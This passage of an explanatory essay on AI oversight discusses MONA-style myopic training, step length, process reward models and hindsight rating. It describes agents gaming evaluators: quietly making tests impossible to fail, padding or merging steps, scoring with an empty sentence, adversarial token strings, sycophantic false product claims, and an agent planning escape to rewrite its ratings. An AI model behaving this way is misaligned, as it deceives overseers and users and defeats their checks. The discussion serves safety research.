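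One-step training also doesn't remove goals the agent acquired elsewhere, perhaps from text by people who plan ahead or from a lasting character its developers gave it. If the coding agent had come to value passing tests for its own sake, it could make the first change to prepare for the third, and training wouldn't penalise this as long as each change scored well.

Even an agent that cares only about its current score could follow a plan if later events can alter that score. Christiano's self-fulfilling prediction about hacking Hugh can also work over time. If the agent predicts that its later self will escape and rewrite today's ratings to favour whatever helped it escape, it has a reason to choose actions that help it escape now. It only needs to expect its later self to cooperate, and needn't care what happens to that self. If Tomas's scores become final before the agent's next action,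 its later self can't reward it this way.

A reader of the MONA blog post compared the agent's successive steps to generations in an economic model. Each generation pursues its own interests, but can predict what the next will do and may try to constrain it. In reply, Shah agreed that a bad enough evaluator could produce such conflicts, though he hoped they would be rare because the evaluator is supposed to make long-term plans possible.

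Tomas can protect himself against approved changes adding up to a plan by looking at more than the latest one. Shah expects evaluators to see what the agent has already done. Before approving the nightly job, Tomas could compare the whole testing system with the version he started from and ask whether he would accept the difference as one change. This is much quicker than checking every combination, since 50 changes contain 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Another reader suggested letting the evaluator undo a step after seeing its result. Both remedies suit software, where old versions are kept. If the agent's steps were emails to Tomas's colleagues, he could reread them all but couldn't undo their effect.

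### How long a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website, but even that may be too long. A safe step might be long for a weak agent, but it might have to be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

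Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A research agent might work for an hour and receive a score for its approach, rather than work for a day and receive one for its result. To find the limit, he would study how the agent could do harm in a given time and test how well evaluators judge work of different lengths. Better tools for evaluators would allow longer steps.

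Steps can also be too short. If each action is about ten tokens, enough to click a button, Shah recommends steps of perhaps a hundred such actions, because an evaluator who sees a single click may not know what it is for.

Designers can also keep the steps short but let training look a few of them ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M*-step myopia. If *r*ᴵ(*t*) is the immediate reward at step *t* and *r*ᴬ(*t*) is the approval at that step, the agent maximises

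E[ *r*ᴵ(*t*) + γ *r*ᴵ(*t* + 1) + … + γᴹ *r*ᴵ(*t* + *M*) ] + *r*ᴬ(*t* + *M* + 1)

The immediate rewards for the current step and the next *M* steps count, and the evaluator's approval of the step after that replaces all later rewards. Unlike a discount, this sets a firm limit on how far ahead rewards count. A reward of 100 that arrives 20 steps later still counts for about 12 with γ at 0.9 and no limit, but for nothing with *M* set to 3.

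Suppose that in Tomas's case the agent gets an immediate reward when the tests pass at the fourth step. That reward counts towards the first change only if *M* is at least 3. With *M* at 2, it counts towards the second and third changes, so if the agent makes the first one for some other reason, training can teach it the rest. The approval term creates another difficulty. The agent's earlier actions affect the situation in which the evaluator gives approval, so the agent has several steps in which to influence the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimising over the whole task.

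Shorter horizons also rule out good strategies that people don't foresee. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks some opening moves that Go programs discovered illustrate this better than the standard example, AlphaGo's surprising Move 37. These openings looked bad until people had played on for about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An evaluator who explored ten moves ahead might approve many of them, so a more thorough evaluator can partly make up for a shorter training horizon.

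Lindner accepts that MONA would miss some exceptional moves, but he expects it to go well beyond what its evaluators could do themselves. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it. In the MONA experiments with language models, the short horizon even improved performance on the intended task, because the reward was flawed. In Go, the reward is accurate because the rules define who wins, so a short horizon can only reduce performance. Most tasks that people want to give AI systems probably have rewards less accurate than Go's but less flawed than those in the experiments, and nobody has measured how much a short horizon reduces performance on a realistic task.

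When the agent produces text, shortening its steps can mean that the evaluator judges each sentence without the rest of the argument. Suppose the agent is writing to persuade Tomas to switch off a check on payments. It writes that the check raised four alarms last week, that none was a real error, and that two other teams have switched their checks off. All three sentences are true, but the other teams don't handle payments. Tomas could approve each sentence even though together they form a misleading argument.

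If Tomas scores the sentences separately, one-step training doesn't reward the agent for an opening that makes a later sentence more persuasive. It also doesn't reward an opening that prepares an honest argument, unless Tomas can tell where the argument is going. To tell, he may have to imagine the argument in enough detail to be persuaded by it, as in Ngo's example of the novelist. He still reads all three sentences, so their effects on him add up however he scores them. He could send each sentence to a different reader, but then nobody would see the whole argument.

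A commenter on the MONA blog post suggested having AI debaters argue about each step of a long chain of reasoning to help evaluators judge it. The debaters could point out that a seemingly insightful step only repeats something from 50,000 tokens earlier. Human raters would also prefer several steps that each make sense to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. This would make it harder to hide a plan inside a step, but would also lose some good reasoning that people don't understand.

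### Step-level scores and where a step ends

Developers already train process reward models, which read a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and score each step. As Lindner told Filan, "process supervision" now usually means training the system to maximise the total of these scores, so it lacks MONA's main protection. Experiments with process reward models are still useful here because they show how well an automated evaluator judges short steps under optimisation pressure.

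In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems using only the scores from a process reward model. They tried two reward models. The first, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. Its scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4 per cent.

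To find out what the model had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so about 43 per cent of its gain came from style.

The second scorer, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the model was getting a perfect score and no correct answers. It answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mistakes for the scorer to penalise.

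One-step training wouldn't have prevented this, because the sentence's perfect score doesn't depend on later steps. An evaluator that checked whether the step brought the solution closer would have rejected it. This scorer's output seems to be affected little by what a step is for. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and gave the scorer only the solution, its score fell by an average of only 0.07.

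The problems were probably too hard for such a small model with any scorer, which makes the low accuracy less surprising. The experiment shows that scores can rise without a matching improvement, but it does not show that a better scorer would have taught this model to solve the problems.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork scorer's average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. It had little effect on a larger Skywork scorer, and the Qwen scorer's average fell slightly. Although the Qwen scorer resisted the strings, it gave a perfect score to an empty sentence, which suggests that resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. The string tests used only eight solutions to new problems.

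A model that writes out its own solution can also influence where the steps begin and end. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models exploited this in opposite ways. In one version, the reward was 40 per cent average step score and 60 per cent a verdict on the solution, and the solutions gained more and more steps during training. In a hypothetical example, a solution with two good steps, one bad step and a verdict of zero earns 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. Adding seven trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.4 × 9/10, or 0.36, although the answer is still wrong.

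Under another scoring method, with no penalty tied to the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step. Limiting an agent to one step at a time does little to constrain it if it can make each step as large as it likes. Designers can define the steps themselves, for example by treating every command as a step, but they still need an evaluator who can tell whether each command is useful.

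### Letting the evaluator see what happened

Evaluators who misjudge a step may judge it better if they see what it led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on chatbots that advise shoppers. A rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how things will turn out, so the chatbot can raise its score by making the rater too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before scoring the conversation.

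In each task, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or none. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A large language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings used in training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot trained this way said two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

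Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who asked about products and received replies written in advance by one of the models. They rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

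| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that hindsight can expose misleading replies that people don't recognise at the time. But the outcome was unusually easy to simulate and judge, since a product either had the feature or didn't. The hindsight method made much less difference on a general test of sycophancy, lowering the score from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better), while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

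In discussing this work, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight is meant to reduce sycophancy, a single-step exploit. But they warn that it lets multi-step exploits back in, as happened in their loan experiment when they based approval on outcomes. For future systems more capable than people, they would keep foresight approval and use other methods against single-step exploits, such as giving evaluators AI assistance.

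The two results are compatible because the evaluators had different weaknesses. Liang and colleagues' raters made bad predictions, and seeing the outcome corrected them. In the loan experiment, the outcome was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, since a decision could be right and still depend on nationality. Hindsight would help Nadia, whose assistant described a damp room as charming, because she would see the room before scoring the description. But it would mislead Tomas, who would see a month of passing tests and give high scores to the three changes that made it impossible for the tests to fail.

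Liang and colleagues argue that their method works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't distort the simulated outcome. But a chatbot can benefit from a mistake it didn't cause. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers this case by defining two models of the world as exploitable if one way of behaving does better than another in the first model and worse in the second. Suppose a simulator always predicts that hotels will pay promised refunds. A chatbot that recommends a hotel with a false refund promise will do well in the simulator, but Nadia will lose her money.

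Ratings also depend on what the rater sees. The buyers in the study learned whether their product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have too. A chatbot that steered them to an expensive but suitable television might not have been rated any lower for it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss important causes and effects when a process has many stages. Tomas's three changes are such a process. To show him what he had approved, a simulation would have to run past the next double charge and report it as an error.
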